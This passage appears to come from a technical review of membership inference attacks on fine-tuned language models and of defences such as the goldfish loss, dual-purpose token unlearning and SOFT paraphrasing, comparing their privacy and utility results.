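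A defence for such models has to reduce the shift in each record's mean loss, so the trainer needs to estimate what the loss would be if the model had not trained on that record. SELENA gets this estimate from an ensemble, which Tran, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *Tokens for Learning, Tokens for Unlearning*, consider to require too much computation for large language models. The variance result comes from models trained from scratch on web text, and it may not hold for a model trained for many passes over a few thousand records.

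### Fine-tuning on private records

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on data for a particular use, such as a clinic's notes. The dataset is often small, and the model is often trained on it more than once. The attacker may also have the original pretrained model and can use it as a reference model without having to train one.

In *SOFT*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how fine-tuning affects a language model's vulnerability to membership inference. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model for three epochs on 1,000 records from each of six text collections and ran ten attacks. Before fine-tuning, the attacks were close to chance on every collection except GitHub code, where the members and non-members themselves differed. Afterwards, the average AUC was 0.82 and the average TPR at an FPR of 1% was 36%. The strongest attack, which divides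 the model's loss by a reference model's loss, found between 70% and 90% of members.

LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, halved the average true-positive rate (TPR) to 18%. Zhang and colleagues report that it also significantly reduced utility.

### The goldfish loss prevents recitation

The goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the training loss so that the model never learns a whole passage word for word. In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) choose these tokens with a hash function that turns the 13 preceding tokens into a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 1/k, the trainer omits the next token from the loss, though the model still reads it as context for later tokens. With k at 4, about a quarter of the tokens are left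 out of the loss. The same passage loses the same tokens wherever it appears, so repeated copies don't train the model to predict the omitted tokens.

Slight uncertainty at each gap in what a model has memorised makes it much less likely to reproduce a long passage exactly. A model that predicts each token with a probability of 0.999 reproduces 256 tokens in a row 77% of the time. If it has to guess a third of those tokens, each with a 0.95 probability of being right, the rate falls to 1%.

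Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 epochs. With the ordinary loss it memorised 84 of them verbatim, and with the goldfish loss none. Later tests extended the result to larger models:

- In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model reproduced most test passages almost perfectly after 128 exposures. Its overlap scores were above 0.95, compared with less than 0.4 under the goldfish loss.
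- In *Democratizing AI* (2025), the goldfish loss reduced exact recall in models of 70 and 405 billion parameters to about the level for control texts.

The defence reduces utility only slightly. Hans and colleagues found no systematic change in benchmark scores, but a model trained with it needed 26.7 billion tokens to match the validation loss of one trained normally on 20 billion.

The goldfish loss did not stop membership inference on the repeated Wikipedia documents. With k at 3 or 4, it cut the loss attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from over 95% to below 10%, but an attack that also uses how well a text compresses, a rough guide to its predictability, still found more than 60% of members. Hans and colleagues warn developers not to rely on the method against membership inference.

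Omitting some tokens from the training loss can stop a model from reciting a text without stopping membership inference, because recitation requires every token to be right, whereas an attacker can add up small changes in loss across all of them. Suppose training lowers the loss by 0.20 on each included token and by 0.05 on each omitted one. With a quarter of the tokens omitted, the average loss still falls by about 0.16. Hayes and colleagues found that membership inference can also succeed where extraction fails in ordinary models. None of the 713 members that LiRA correctly identified was practical to extract, and the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

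### Learning some tokens and unlearning others

Tran and colleagues' dual-purpose training, called DuoLearn, compares each token's loss with an estimate of what it would be without memorisation. The trainer first fine-tunes a reference model on separate data from the same source. During the main training, each token gets a score:

s = (loss under the model in training) − (loss under the reference model)

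1. The trainer labels the 60% of tokens in the batch with the highest scores as hard.
2. Of the 20% with the lowest scores, the trainer labels those at or below zero as memorised.
3. The trainer minimises (average loss on hard tokens) − α × (average loss on memorised tokens), with α at 0.8 for GPT-2.

If a token has a loss of 0.5 under the main model and 1.7 under the reference model, its score is the difference, −1.2, and the trainer would probably unlearn it. A token with losses of 0.5 and 0.4 is easy for both models, and with a score of 0.1 it is not unlearned. RelaxLoss uses the same kind of gradient ascent, but it acts on whole batches and doesn't compare losses with a reference model.

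The reference model is essential. When Tran and colleagues selected tokens by raw loss instead, test perplexity rose during training. Without the unlearning term, the method reduced the attacks' success only slightly. The next table gives results for fine-tuning on 3,000 Wikipedia records, including the AUC of an attack that subtracts a separate reference model's loss.

| Training | GPT-2 (124M): perplexity | GPT-2: attack AUC | Llama-2 (7B): perplexity | Llama-2: attack AUC |
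|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 34.4 | 0.51 | 7.01 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.7 | 0.97 | 3.83 | 0.94 |
| Goldfish loss | 12.9 | 0.95 | 3.84 | 0.93 |
| DP-SGD | 18.5 | 0.54 | 4.49 | 0.52 |
| Dual-purpose training | 13.6 | 0.46 | 4.01 | 0.44 |

Dual-purpose training kept 93% of ordinary fine-tuning's reduction in loss on both GPT-2 and Llama-2, while DP-SGD kept 62% and 74% respectively. On a collection of news articles, dual-purpose training kept less of the reduction for the smaller models, 72% for GPT-2 and 62% for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

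At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack's true positive rate on GPT-2 fell from 57% to 1% on Wikipedia, while under the goldfish loss it rose to 63%. On the news data, the attack found less than 3% of members at that false positive rate even without a defence, so those results are weak evidence about confident identifications.

Tran and colleagues also tested a privacy backdoor, in which the attacker supplies the model that the victim fine-tunes, then uses that model as the reference. On GPT-2 and the news data, the AUC was 0.91 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.50 with dual-purpose training. They did not test an attacker who copies the token rule and looks for its traces. The AUC of 0.44 on Llama-2 suggests that such traces exist, because it means members tend to look less familiar than non-members. An attacker who reversed the guess would reach 0.56.

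### Rewriting records with low losses

SOFT changes the training records, not the loss function. After one ordinary pass over the data, the trainer computes the average loss on a validation set at the start of each later epoch. Any training record with a loss below that average counts as vulnerable, and another language model paraphrases it. By default, that model paraphrases only the second half of the record.

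The rule uses raw loss, so it can choose the wrong records to rewrite. Suppose the average validation loss is 2.5. The rule rewrites a standard disclaimer with a loss of 1.0, even if its loss was already 1.0 before fine-tuning. It leaves an unusual medical note unchanged after its loss has fallen from 4.5 to 2.8, although the large drop makes the note a much better target for LiRA.

Against ordinary attacks, SOFT cut the average AUC from 0.82 to 0.54 and the average TPR at an FPR of 1% from 36% to 3%. On scientific papers from ArXiv, perplexity was 12.26 before fine-tuning, 9.78 after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.49 with SOFT. Zhang and colleagues describe SOFT's perplexity as only 7% higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning, but the difference amounts to about three-tenths of the reduction in loss from ordinary fine-tuning. When a language model generated questions about the training texts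 and graded the answers, the score was 0.66 with SOFT and 0.68 without it.

They also tried three adaptive attacks on the ArXiv model. All the figures below are for their ensemble attack, which combines several membership signals.

| Defence and attacker | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.807 | 25.8% |
| SOFT, ordinary attack | 0.568 | 3.3% |
| SOFT, attacker paraphrases each text with the same settings | 0.575 | 13.6% |
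| SOFT, attacker knows the paraphraser and selection rule but not the settings | 0.595 | 14.9% |
| SOFT, attacker targets only the records left unchanged | 0.651 | 8.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks do not affect the defence, which fits the small changes in AUC but not the changes in TPR. The best adaptive attack found more than four times as many members as the ordinary attack, and over half as many as the attack on the undefended model. The ensemble is also not their strongest attack. The loss-ratio attack had a TPR of 89% on the undefended ArXiv model, and they report no adaptive version of it.

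SOFT also depends on a good paraphraser. Zhang and colleagues used commercial models such as GPT-4, which would require many developers to send private records to another company. With BART, an older open model, the loss attack's AUC was still low at 0.57, but its TPR was 13.7%, compared with 13.1% without a defence. Even a good paraphrase can keep the sensitive facts, and the high question-answering score suggests the model still learns them.

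### Newer attacks

The 2026 attacks use the loss on parts of a text instead of the average over the whole text. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) measures loss over short windows. In the letter example, average loss would drop by 0.5 in a ten-token window with five memorised tokens, compared with 0.04 over the whole letter. SOFT reduced this attack's AUC from 0.84 to about 0.49. However, the attack is general and does not involve reproducing SOFT's paraphrases.

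Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, check whether the correct token still has a raised probability where the model predicts the wrong one. Their attack found 14.0% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 1.8% for earlier work, without training a reference model. It could be a demanding test for dual-purpose training, which keeps training the model on its hardest tokens.

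Dual-purpose training and SOFT were tested against attacks that use a single reference model, but not against LiRA. The computation LiRA requires is a weak reason to omit it when the dataset is small. Tran and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 3,000 records using one GPU, and each epoch took about two minutes with ordinary fine-tuning and under three with their defence. At the slower speed, training 64 shadow models for 20 epochs each would take about two and a half days.
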